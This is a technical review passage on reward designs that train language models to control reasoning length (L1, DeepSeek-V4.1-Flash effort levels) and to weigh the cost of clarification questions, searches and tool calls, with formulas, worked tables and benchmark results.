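With this reward, the best length on nearly all problems is exactly N, whether or not the model needs that many tokens. Let p(L) again be the chance of solving the problem with L tokens. Below N, each extra token adds 0.0003 to the expected reward, plus any increase in p. Above N, each extra token subtracts 0.0003, so more reasoning raises the expected reward only if p rises by more than three percentage points per 100 tokens. That is very steep, since a model improving at that rate would go from never solving a problem to always solving it within about 3,300 tokens.

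Ordinary length penalties can push a model toward ever shorter responses, because GRPO magnifies small differences in length when every response in a group is correct. The same magnification happens with this design, but it improves length control because the highest-scoring responses are those whose lengths are closest to N.

Exact lengths are wasteful on easy problems, however. Someone with a limit of 3,600 tokens doesn't usually want the model to use all of them on a sum it could do in 300. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps with a second reward, to produce L1-Max:

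R = y × clip(α × (N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A correct answer scores 0.5 if it is exactly N tokens long, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer. Wrong answers always score 0. L1-Max keeps the first reward for prompts that ask for an exact length.

With N at 2,000 and α at 0.0003 in both formulas, the rewards are:

| Tokens used | Exact, correct | Exact, wrong | Max, correct | Max, wrong |
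|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Despite its name, the Max reward doesn't treat N as a sharp limit. The score of a correct answer falls by 0.3 per 1,000 tokens on both sides of N, and a correct answer that overshoots slightly still beats a wrong one. What N changes is how much the model stands to lose. The expected reward is p(L) × (0.5 + α(N − L)), and its derivative is zero where

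p′(L) / p(L) = α / (0.5 + α(N − L))

Suppose a model has used 1,000 tokens. If N is 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.0006, so another 100 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 6% of its current value. If N is 2,000, the threshold drops to 3.75%. If N is 3,000, the reward is clipped at 1, and further reasoning does not yet lower it. Raising N therefore works much like reducing a per-token penalty, and the model can use fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones.

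### How well L1 works on mathematics

Aggarwal and Welleck mainly compared L1 with S1, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) that needs no length training. When the model's reasoning reaches the token budget, the software running the model cuts it off and makes the model answer. If the model tries to finish early, the software inserts the word "Wait" so that the model continues. On four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, with budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, at least doubling its accuracy. The gap narrowed as the budget grew.

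This comparison somewhat favors L1. Aggarwal and Welleck applied S1 to the original DeepScaleR model, which had learned to reason with up to 24,000 tokens, while L1 had 700 more training steps with a maximum of 4,000 tokens. Part of the gap may come from this extra training on short reasoning rather than from the length instruction.

Forced stopping also does better when the budget is less tight. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and chose the best of four budgets. Average length on MATH-500 fell from about 5,900 tokens to 3,200, and accuracy stayed at 81%. Much of the removed text was repetition. But they also found that capping the reasoning doesn't cap the full response. With a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, responses often ran to 2,000 tokens or more, longer than with a limit of 1,000,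 because the model moved its working into the written solution.

A fairer baseline for measuring how length control affects accuracy is a version of DeepScaleR that Aggarwal and Welleck retrained with the same 4,000-token maximum but no length instruction. L1-Exact scored about one point lower on average. L1-Max matched the baseline, often using as few as half the tokens that L1-Exact used. So following length instructions seems to reduce accuracy only slightly within the range of lengths the model trained on.

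L1 lost some of the original model's ability on long problems. On AIME 2025, the original scored 27.3%, the retrained version without length control 25.4%, L1-Exact 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%. With only 30 problems, the differences between the last three could easily be noise. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with longer responses would close the gap with the original, but they didn't have the computing power to try it.

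L1 is surprisingly good at short lengths. L1-Max averaged 47.8% on the four benchmarks when it used as many tokens as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, which averaged 45.6%. It also beat the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which doesn't reason at length, by about five points at equal length. A model that first learns long reasoning can apparently shorten it to a few hundred tokens and still do better than a model that only ever wrote short solutions.

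One example shows how a longer response can improve accuracy. The problem asks for the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers, and the correct answer is 540. When asked for 512 tokens, the model reduced the problem to the square root of 324² + 432², but miscalculated the sum as 391,600 instead of 291,600 and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right, checked the square root and answered 540. This is consistent with a word count across many responses, in which words of self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

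Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics. Individual responses missed the target by more, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in the average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the largest budgets, probably because the model became less likely to exceed the target on hard problems. Users can't adjust that trade-off because α is fixed.

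L1 was a small research model, but NAVER Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, soon applied the same method to a commercial one, described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps with the Exact reward and then about 100 with the Max reward. To speed up learning, it drew N from only five values: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The longest target was four times L1's.

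### Labels that stand for penalties

A prompt can also name a level of effort instead of an amount. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with three labels, SHORT, MODERATE and LONG, each followed by a short instruction, such as to provide only the essential steps. With a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, the penalty for a correct answer is 0.3 if it exceeds 1,024 tokens under SHORT or 2,048 under MODERATE, and there is no penalty under LONG. Under every label, wrong answers lose up to 0.1 in proportion to their length, to discourage the model from using many tokens on problems it can't solve.

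A language model already associates the words "short" and "long" with length, which helps early in training. But the user doesn't see the length thresholds between labels, and the model could learn the same behaviour from arbitrary labels. Three labels also allow only three settings.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: an effort level from 1 to 100

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a numerical version of this design in a model launched in September 2026 with 552 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as L1. The system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) starts with a line that gives a reasoning effort b from 1 to 100, with a note that higher numbers request more thorough reasoning. DeepSeek used the method for both single answers and agents that work over many turns.

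For every training problem, the model writes several responses at each of a few effort levels. Responses to the same problem at the same effort level form a subgroup, and training compares each response only with the average of its subgroup. If two identical correct responses were written at different effort levels, the low-effort one would get a lower reward because its penalty per token is larger. Comparing them directly would discourage the low-effort response and encourage the high-effort one, although neither is a better response to its own prompt. Within a subgroup the penalty per token is the same, so a difference in reward reflects a difference in correctness or length.

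The length part of the reward is

r = −min(Cmax, k(b) × L / Lnorm)

where L is the number of reasoning tokens, Lnorm is a reference length and Cmax is the largest amount a response can lose. The coefficient k(b) falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − bmin) / τ)

Here bmin is the lowest effort used in training and k₀ is the coefficient at that effort. Raising b by τ multiplies the coefficient by about 0.37, so a smaller τ separates the effort levels more widely.

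DeepSeek did not publish its constants, so the table uses invented values: bmin = 25, k₀ = 0.4, τ = 25, Lnorm = 10,000 tokens and Cmax = 0.5.

| Effort b | k(b) | Penalty at 5,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.500 (cap) |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.074 | 0.147 | 0.500 (cap) |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

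With these numbers, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens scores 0.60 at effort 25 and 0.98 at effort 100. As long as the cap is below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. But at effort 25, a response reaches the cap after 12,500 tokens. Additional tokens then don't lower its score, so the model has no incentive to stop.

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would be especially harmful here. In a subgroup where all the answers are correct and below the cap, it would cancel k(b) as it cancels a fixed weight, so training would push for shorter responses as hard at effort 100 as at effort 25. DeepSeek's description of the method includes subtracting the subgroup average but doesn't mention this division, although an appendix lists "subgroup reward normalization" among the reasons actual lengths may differ from those its theory predicts.

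### Why the penalty falls exponentially

The theory is an argument from marginal benefit. On a given problem, the best length at effort b is the one that maximises p(L) − k(b) × L / Lnorm, which gives the condition

p′(L) = k(b) / Lnorm

This is the rule for plain subtraction, with a price that now depends on effort. DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of extra reasoning itself shrinks exponentially, so that p′(L) = a × exp(−L/s). The number a is the benefit of the first tokens, and s measures how slowly the benefit fades. Substituting both exponentials and taking logarithms gives

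L* = s × ln(a × Lnorm / k₀) + (s/τ) × (b − bmin)

So the best length rises linearly with effort, by s/τ tokens per point. If s is 5,000 tokens and τ is 25, each point of effort adds 200 tokens, and each step in the table adds 5,000. On problems where reasoning keeps helping for longer, s is larger, so each point adds more tokens.

If the penalty instead fell in equal steps from 0.40 to 0.02, length would increase much less evenly across the effort scale. With s at 5,000, raising effort from 25 to 50 would add about 1,900 tokens, from 50 to 75 about 3,100, and from 75 to 100 about 10,000.

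DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation that can fail because the effort instruction may change the model's strategy directly, agents take different numbers of turns, and the derivation doesn't apply once a response reaches the cap. The measured lengths increase with effort, but unevenly, despite the exponential schedule. DeepSeek found that effort 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as effort 25. On a straight line between those points, effort 70 would use about three-quarters of the tokens that effort 100 does. But efforts between 60 and 80 used less than half as many tokens as effort 100, and for agents the final step up to 100 made trajectories 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

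### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek tested the model at efforts from 25 to 100. Average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. On each benchmark, average length grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1, and accuracy never fell as effort increased.

The gains varied widely across the eight benchmarks. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as average length went from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. Accuracy on a related set of Apex problems rose 11.5 points. These two sets account for about 70% of the total gain. The gain was only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Someone who asks mostly ordinary questions would gain little from maximum effort, and DeepSeek recommends reserving it for the most difficult tasks.

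The results for coding agents are weaker. In the main comparison, raising effort from 25 to 100 increased accuracy from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line. DeepSeek says in the main text that accuracy on software engineering rises steadily with effort. An appendix repeats both tests with three scaffolds, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its turns. Token use rose with effort in all six combinations of test and scaffold, but accuracy followed "only loosely", with plateaus and dips at intermediate settings in most of them.

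Some of those dips may be noise, since DeepSeek's agent evaluations use only three runs per task on Terminal-Bench and eight on DeepSWE. Still, the setting controls these agents' token use much more reliably than their success. Its effect also depends on the scaffold. On DeepSWE, raising effort added comparatively few tokens and little accuracy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The increases in tokens and accuracy were largest in the minimal version of DeepSeek's own scaffold. An agent can use more tokens to read more files or run more tests, but whether this helps depends on its tools and on whether its first approach was sound.

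Customers of DeepSeek's API choose among three effort tiers, "low" (50), "high" (75) and "max" (100), so they can't select an effort below 50 through these tiers. DeepSeek has also released the model, so people who run their own copy can write any number from 1 to 100 in the system prompt.

### The same idea for tool calls

An effort setting can also control how many tool calls an agent makes. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes agents trained with two effort tiers, low and high, plus a default for prompts that don't mention effort. The tier determines the size of the penalty for excessive tool calls and of the bonus for saving them. Tasks differ widely in how many calls they need, so the penalty doesn't depend on the raw number alone.

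The reward multiplies the value of a completed task by an efficiency factor, so a failed task scores 0 however few calls it took, and any completed task scores higher. An additive penalty can make giving up the best option. At 0.1 per call, an agent that completes a task worth 1 with 12 calls scores −0.2, while one that stops immediately scores 0. Multiplying is the tool-call equivalent of penalising length only in correct answers, and it has the same disadvantage. The reward never favours giving up, at any effort tier, even when success takes more calls than it is worth.

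### An amount or a hidden price

L1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are trained in similar ways but give users different controls. L1's prompt includes a budget in tokens, while DeepSeek's includes a level that corresponds to a penalty per token, which the user never sees.

With a budget of N tokens, a user can estimate the cost and waiting time before sending a request, and can count the tokens afterwards to check whether the model complied. This makes a budget the natural choice for applications such as a voice assistant that must answer within a few seconds. But N is hard to choose well, because the user has to know how much reasoning a problem needs, usually without having solved it. At least with L1-Exact, using the same N for a mixed set of problems wastes tokens on the easy ones and leaves too few for the hard ones.

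A per-token penalty lets the model decide how many tokens to use on each problem. At effort 25, DeepSeek's model averaged 4,600 tokens on AIME 2026 and 29,100 on MathArena Apex, with no change to the prompt. If the model judges well how much further reasoning would help, it also divides tokens efficiently among problems. However, users can't predict the length of any single response, so DeepSeek's claim that customers can estimate costs in advance holds only for averages over a familiar kind of task.

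An effort level also has no units. Users can't tell from an effort of 75 how much accuracy the model will give up to save 1,000 tokens, and the same number may represent a different trade-off in the next version of the model. They can only infer the trade-off from results. On MathArena Apex, moving from effort 25 to 100 gained about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 extra tokens, but this figure doesn't predict the gain on users' own tasks. A higher level isn't always better, either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models and found that a model can fail at higher effort on tasks it solves at lower effort.

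Token limits and per-token penalties differ less sharply in the rewards than in the prompts. The prompt for L1-Max specifies a number of tokens, but the model's training reward uses that number much like a per-token penalty.

A prompt can also state the penalties explicitly, as Berant and colleagues do for each question and each word. The user then knows how many points each question or word loses, and the same number means the same thing for every model. But while L1 can follow its instruction by keeping track of length, an assistant given a penalty of "20 points per question" must also estimate how many points a question would gain.

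## When does a model trained on costs ask, list answers or guess?

Berant and colleagues use trial and error to teach an assistant what a question is worth. The assistant holds hundreds of thousands of conversations with a simulated user at different costs, and training reinforces whichever kind of reply was worth its cost on average. In their main experiments, the assistant and the simulated user both start as Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, but only the assistant is trained.

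### A simulated user with one reading in mind

Every conversation starts from a question with a known list of readings and a correct answer for each. A program picks one reading at random and gives it to the simulated user, which sends the assistant only the original question. The assistant also receives the values of α, the cost per clarification question, and β, the cost per word of the answer. It can then guess, list answers or ask.

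If the assistant asks a question, the simulated user answers based on its interpretation without revealing all of it. For example, if the interpretation is the first Harry Potter book in the UK, the simulated user replies "the book" when asked whether it means the book or the film, and "I do not know" when asked about hard or soft covers. When the simulated user picks the final answer out of the assistant's reply, it is instructed not to use its own knowledge, because otherwise a useless reply could still lead to a correct answer.

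The assistant can ask at most one question, so it has four options: guess, list, ask and then guess, or ask and then list. The last is useful when one question doesn't settle everything. If the user answers "the book", for example, the assistant can still give both the British and the American year. Berant and colleagues chose this limit because their questions typically have only one ambiguous aspect, but as a result the model never learns when to stop asking.

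Simulated users probably make questions look more valuable than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Berant and colleagues got similar results with a different model as the user, but it followed the same cooperative instructions.

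The program also treats all readings as equally likely. If four in five people who ask about Harry Potter mean the book, guessing the book is right 80% of the time, so a question is worth asking only when α is below 20. The model learns a threshold of 50 instead, because it is trained as if the two readings were equally likely.

### Two sets of questions

AmbigQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the assistant answers from memory. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has could refer to the men's team or the women's. Berant and colleagues found some of the annotated interpretations implausible, so they kept only questions for which Gemini 2.0 Flash and the human annotators agreed on whether the question was ambiguous. This left 1,776 training questions and 382 for evaluation, two-thirds of them ambiguous. The filtering also removed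 borderline cases, which are common in practice and probably the hardest to decide.

PACIFIC consists of questions about companies' financial reports, and only the assistant sees the report. "What was the net carrying amount of long-term debt?" is ambiguous if the table covers both 2018 and 2019. The follow-up "How about 2018?" looks vague but is clear from the conversation so far. PACIFIC has 3,744 questions for training and 640 for evaluation, half of them ambiguous.

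Accuracy on both sets is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the submitted answer and the correct one. *Precision* is the share of submitted words that are correct, *recall* is the share of correct words that were submitted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, scaled from 0 to 100. For example, the correct answer to an AmbigQA question about when Frontier, a telephone company, took over Verizon's business in California is "April 1, 2016". The trained assistant's answer, "April 1, 2017", scores 67 because two of its three words are correct, while "2016" alone would score only 50. F1 is therefore a rough measure even for short factual answers, and it would be of little use for judging advice or essays.

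### Three rounds of sampling and imitation

The training method, *Reinforced Self-Training*, alternates between sampling conversations and training the model to imitate the best ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The program samples 192 conversations about a question. For each one it draws α from 0, 2 and 20 and β from 0.1, 0.7 and 5, so each of the nine combinations gets about 21 conversations.
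2. It discards conversations whose final answer has an F1 below 10 on AmbigQA or 40 on PACIFIC, and those in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's reply.
3. For each combination of costs, it groups the remaining conversations by course of action. It averages the reward within each reading and then across readings, and picks the course with the highest average.
4. For each reading, it adds the best conversation that followed this course to the training set. The model then learns to reproduce the assistant's turns.

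The second and third rounds sample from the updated model. The same question can enter the training set with a guess as the reply under one pair of costs and a clarification question under another. Only the two numbers in the prompt differ, so the model has to use them to choose its reply.

### Two kinds of luck

The third step averages rewards because the best single conversation is often a lucky guess, as in the Harry Potter example. If asking has the highest average reward on the Louisville question, the training set gets one conversation about the men's team and one about the women's, and both begin with a clarification question.

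To test whether grouping matters, Berant and colleagues trained a model for one round without it, by having the model imitate the highest-scoring conversation for each question. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the average reward was −11.54 without grouping and 2.03 with it. On PACIFIC the difference was small, 44.80 without grouping and 45.75 with it.

Lucky guessing wouldn't produce the large AmbigQA effect, though. A model that had learned to guess would have low costs and low accuracy. Without grouping, F1 was slightly higher (18.4, against 17.3 with grouping), and the average cost of a conversation (F1 minus reward) doubled from 15 points to 30.

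Luck in recalling facts is a more likely explanation. Before training, the model asks a question in about two-thirds of its AmbigQA conversations, lists answers in nearly as many, and usually gets the answer wrong. When it happens to produce the right fact, the conversation usually also contains a needless question or a long list, so imitating it teaches the model to be wasteful. Averaging over all conversations of the same type reduces both kinds of luck.

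The filter may let some lucky guesses back in, because the published algorithm applies it before averaging. A guess of "1998" when the user meant 2001 has an F1 of 0, so the filter removes it, and the average for guessing could then cover only the reading on which the guess was right. Berant and colleagues don't specify how they treat a reading with no remaining conversations. The filter removes many conversations on AmbigQA, where low F1 ruled out 66% in the first round and 52% in the third. On PACIFIC the share fell from 25% to 11%.

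### What training gained

These are the results on ambiguous questions after three rounds, averaged over all nine combinations of costs:

| Method | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA F1 | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, untrained | −34.49 | 16.16 | 11.46 | 55.28 |
| Prompted to estimate rewards first | −20.11 | 16.44 | 33.00 | 50.04 |
| Always answer | 1.32 | 14.33 | 42.44 | 52.25 |
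| Always ask, then answer | −9.59 | 16.30 | 45.48 | 62.70 |
| Always list | −46.48 | 15.67 | −21.39 | 54.63 |
| Trained on direct answers | 3.64 | 16.40 | 13.59 | 57.55 |
| Trained on costs | 6.63 | 19.94 | 54.32 | 65.73 |
| Oracle | 15.81 | 23.13 | 65.24 | 73.89 |

The prompted model's instructions include the reward formula, the current costs and several worked examples. Yet on AmbigQA it does much worse than a model that always answers directly, mainly because its lists are long. The average rewards imply that, without training, its lists run to about 32 words, which lowers the reward by 3 points at the lowest β and 160 at the highest.

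Training on costs raised the AmbigQA reward by 41 points, but fewer than 4 of those came from accuracy. The rest came from shorter answers and fewer questions. On PACIFIC, accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the 43-point gain. The reward improved at all nine combinations of costs. The trained model asks less as α rises and lists answers less as β rises, including at some values not used in training.

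Untrained prompting is a weak baseline, however. On AmbigQA, a model trained only to imitate its best direct answers scored 3.64, three points below the model trained on costs. The two scored about the same on the unambiguous questions, at 30.99 and 31.36. Most of the gain from training on AmbigQA could therefore have come from teaching the model to answer briefly. The results on PACIFIC are better evidence that choosing among actions is worthwhile. There, the trained model beat the best fixed strategy by almost 9 points both on ambiguous questions, where the best fixed strategy was always asking, and on unambiguous ones, where it was always answering.

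The trained model asked a question in 40% of conversations about ambiguous AmbigQA questions and listed answers in 18%. On PACIFIC the figures were 43% and 15%. The model also asked a question in about a quarter of conversations where the AmbigQA question was unambiguous. These needless questions may not be mistakes, because α was 0 in a third of the conversations and asking then carried no penalty. A developer who sets α to 0 should expect needless questions, which a real user would still find annoying.

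The *oracle* in the last row uses the same trained model but picks the best course of action for each question in hindsight. Its rewards are 9 to 11 points higher on ambiguous questions, which Berant and colleagues treat as room for improvement. Some of that difference is probably due to luck, because the oracle takes the highest of several noisy averages. It gained 7 points of F1 even on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, which have only one reading.

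### Why asking pays more on PACIFIC

In these experiments the penalty for asking a question averages 7.3 points, the mean of 0, 2 and 20. On PACIFIC, the untrained model's F1 is 10.4 points higher when it always asks than when it always answers, which more than offsets the penalty. On AmbigQA the gain is only 2.0 points, less than the penalty.

The difference arises because the user's reply helps the assistant more on PACIFIC than on AmbigQA. On PACIFIC the answer is in the report, so once the assistant knows which year the user means, it knows where to look. On AmbigQA the assistant may learn that the user means the women's team and still not know how many titles the team has won. Even on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, the untrained model's direct answers score only 35.6, compared with 71.5 on PACIFIC.

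A question's value therefore depends on the model as well as on the ambiguity. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into training. From the same point in a conversation, it runs some continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question and others in which the agent proceeds as usual. The difference in average outcome is the value of that question to that agent. For example, asking which airline the user prefers is informative, but it doesn't help an agent choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking for an arrival deadline can settle the choice. *CLEAT* keeps measuring these values as the agent improves, which worked better than using fixed estimates in all six settings compared. Berant and colleagues get a coarser version of the same benefit by sampling from the latest model in each round.

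So results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. A model that knows more has more to gain from learning which fact the user wants, but may also be able to list several correct answers in a few words. The other models that Berant and colleagues trained were even smaller. Gemma 2 2B's score on ambiguous PACIFIC questions rose from 26.27 to 43.34 after one round. Qwen 3 4B's score rose from −265.92 to 3.83, but the starting figure implies answers of about 150 words. The trained Qwen asked in only 6% of conversations even when asking carried no penalty, so it mainly learned to be brief.

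### Learning what to ask

Training also improved the questions the model asked. In one PACIFIC example, the user asks in which year "transition costs and project assets" were below 100 million. The table lists that item twice, once under other current assets and once under other assets. The prompted model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", which didn't clarify the category, and then answered 2018, the correct year for the other category. The trained model asked which category the user meant and correctly answered 2020.

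To test how much the wording matters, Berant and colleagues trained a model only on the choice of action, not on the text of the questions and answers. After one round, F1 on ambiguous PACIFIC questions was 50.8, compared with 62.4 for the full method. On AmbigQA it fell to 6.8, less than half of what the untrained model scores by always answering, so this training seems to have damaged the model's ability to write answers. Yet its reward on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 4.46, higher than the full method's 2.03 at the same stage, because its replies had such low costs. Averaging reward over costs this high can therefore favour a model with low-cost replies even if its answers are nearly always wrong.

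### Training to clarify without a price

Earlier work usually treats asking as right or wrong regardless of its cost. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT, a method in which the assistant can only ask or answer, and a label in the training data gives the correct action for each turn. Training uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. At first, the better response comes from the dataset, and the worse one is an artificial response that takes the opposite action.

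The model being trained then writes its own response. If it takes the wrong action, its response becomes the worse one in the pair. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole exchange becomes the better example if that answer is correct and the worse example if it isn't. The model therefore learns both to ask questions and to use the replies.

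With only 50 PACIFIC conversations, ACT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for choosing correctly between asking and answering to 82.2, from 69.0 with ordinary imitation of the dataset. The F1 of answers that followed a clarification question rose from 43.5 to 57.2, but only to 50.1 without the simulated continuations. Over all conversations, answer F1 rose only from 61.3 to 61.9, even though the model made better decisions about when to ask.

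ACT can't choose to list the possible answers, a kind of reply that Chen and colleagues' paper classes as overhedging. In one ACT example, a user asks for the total liabilities of a company called IMFT, and the table gives $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The model trained by imitation answers $909. The ACT model asks which year, is told 2018, and answers $1,305. A seven-word list, "$909 in 2019 and $1,305 in 2018", would also cover both years. At α = 20 and β = 0.1, that list would score 99.3 in Berant and colleagues' formula, while the ACT model's question followed by a one-word answer would score 79.9.

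The labels are a weakness too. In a 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the labelled need for clarification is objective, which may be false. Later methods still depend on such labels. For example, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward bonus that depends on whether a question is labelled ambiguous. Berant and colleagues' approach doesn't need a label for the right action, because the costs determine it. But it does need a full list of readings with a correct answer to each, which is harder to collect than a yes-or-no label.

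### When one question is not enough

In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a shopper refers to an item in a scene, and the assistant must identify it after asking at most three questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Each question subtracts 0.1, equivalent to five percentage points of accuracy. When two candidates are left, a question that separates them raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, so with a penalty this small, the assistant should keep asking until one candidate remains.

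A model that had first learned this rule by imitation could lose it in reinforcement learning. In one of five GRPO runs, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more than one. Fewer than a tenth of the test cases were of this kind, so the average reward fell only from 0.938 to 0.881. Lucky guesses may again be the cause. With two candidates left after one question, a correct guess scores 0.9, while asking again and answering correctly scores 0.8. GRPO also penalises wrong guesses, but it compares only four conversations at a time, so a run of lucky guesses can still reinforce guessing.

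Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoided the problem by freezing the model that writes the questions and answers and training only a small component to choose between them. All five runs ended with a reward of about 0.94. Their result may explain why training on actions alone went so badly for Berant and colleagues, who altered the same model that had to write the answers.

The opposite failure is asking too much. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with RegretBench, a test that allows up to five questions. A model earns a reward of 1 for identifying what the user meant. It loses a small amount for every token it writes, and more for wasted steps, such as asking a question that doesn't separate the possible readings or asking another once the meaning is clear. *Regret* is the difference between the model's total reward and that of a reference planner, a program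 that has a list of the possible readings and the questions that tell them apart.

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both identified the right meaning about 79% of the time, even though Llama averaged 2.1 turns of clarification and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2. Llama's reward was 0.44 and GPT-4.1's was 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the planner, but achieved less than half of the planner's improvement over answering immediately. The planner has information the models lack, so the gap overstates how much a better assistant could gain.

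K2Think V2, a reasoning model, had the most extreme result in the study. It succeeded 74% of the time but took 4.1 turns and had an average reward of −4.24. Token costs account for 4.58 points of the loss and penalties for only 0.48, though Ta and colleagues attribute the low reward to excessive turns, high costs and penalties. Per turn, K2Think's token cost was roughly 12 times GPT-4.1's, so it would have scored badly even with far fewer questions.

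Extra questions are less useful when the user is less helpful. When Ta and colleagues changed the simulated user from cooperative to vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.0 turns instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. With a user who sometimes gave contradictory answers, it took 2.3 turns and did no better. An assistant that learned the value of a question from cooperative users would keep asking in these conversations because it would overestimate how much each reply helps.

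## Can a model weigh a cost without knowing how likely it is to be right?

A clarification question is worth asking when its cost, α, is below the expected gain in accuracy, δ. The prompt gives α, but the model has to estimate δ. Suppose a model answers ambiguous questions correctly half the time but estimates its accuracy at 95%. At α = 20, it expects asking to add only 5 points, so it answers without asking. Asking would actually add 50 points, 30 more than α. The model weighs the cost correctly against its estimate of δ, but that estimate is too low, so it chooses the wrong action. It would also answer without asking at α = 10 or α = 40, so an observer could easily conclude that it ignores cost.

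Berant and colleagues' assistant has to learn from its rewards both how to weigh a stated cost and how much a question is likely to help. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) separate the two by estimating the relevant probabilities first. They then put these estimates in the prompt with the costs and let the model decide what to do. If the model then chooses well, its problem was that it lacked the estimates, not that it reasoned badly about costs.

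### A discount instead of a subtraction

Where Berant and colleagues subtract costs, Ding and colleagues multiply. Their basic reward is

R = y × γᵗ

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of searches or other checks before the answer, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.8, a correct answer scores 1 with no checks, 0.8 after one and 0.64 after two. With a lower γ, each check reduces the score by a larger fraction.

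A wrong answer scores 0 no matter how many checks came before it. Subtracting a penalty for each check would instead lower the score whether the answer is right or wrong. With a penalty of 0.2 per check, a wrong answer after two checks would score −0.4.

The discount, like a length penalty that applies only to correct answers, reduces the expected reward less when a correct answer is unlikely. At γ = 0.8, one check lowers the expected reward by 18 points if the chance of a correct answer is 90%, but by only 2 points if it is 10%.

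A discount makes sense when delay reduces the value of a correct answer. It fits effort less well, because a user who answers two questions and then gets a wrong answer has still made the effort.

### When to look something up

Let a be the model's chance of answering correctly from memory, and r its chance after looking the question up. Answering now has an expected reward of a. Looking it up first has an expected reward of γ × r. So the model should look it up when

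γ × r ≥ a

With a subtracted cost c, the rule would be r − c ≥ a. Here is the discounted version for a question that the model has a 25% chance of answering from memory and a 58% chance of answering after a search:

| γ | Look it up | Answer now | Better choice | Loss from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.377 | 0.25 | Look it up | 0.127 |
| 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.25 | Look it up | 0.040 |
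| 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.25 | Answer | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.25 | Answer | 0.134 |

A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% will answer immediately in every row. This is a mistake in the first two rows, but in the second it loses only 0.04. A wrong estimate causes a large loss only when it changes the decision and one option is much better than the other.

### Three boxes and a prize

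The simplest of Ding and colleagues' three experiments has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. At each step the model can check a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or pick a box and end the game. In one example the boxes have probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28% of containing the prize, and γ is 0.2. Picking the second box immediately has an expected reward of 0.68. If the model checks that box first, it finds the prize 68% of the time. Otherwise it picks the third box, which now has a probability of 0.28/0.32 = 87.5%. The expected reward of checking first is therefore 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, so the model should pick the second box immediately.

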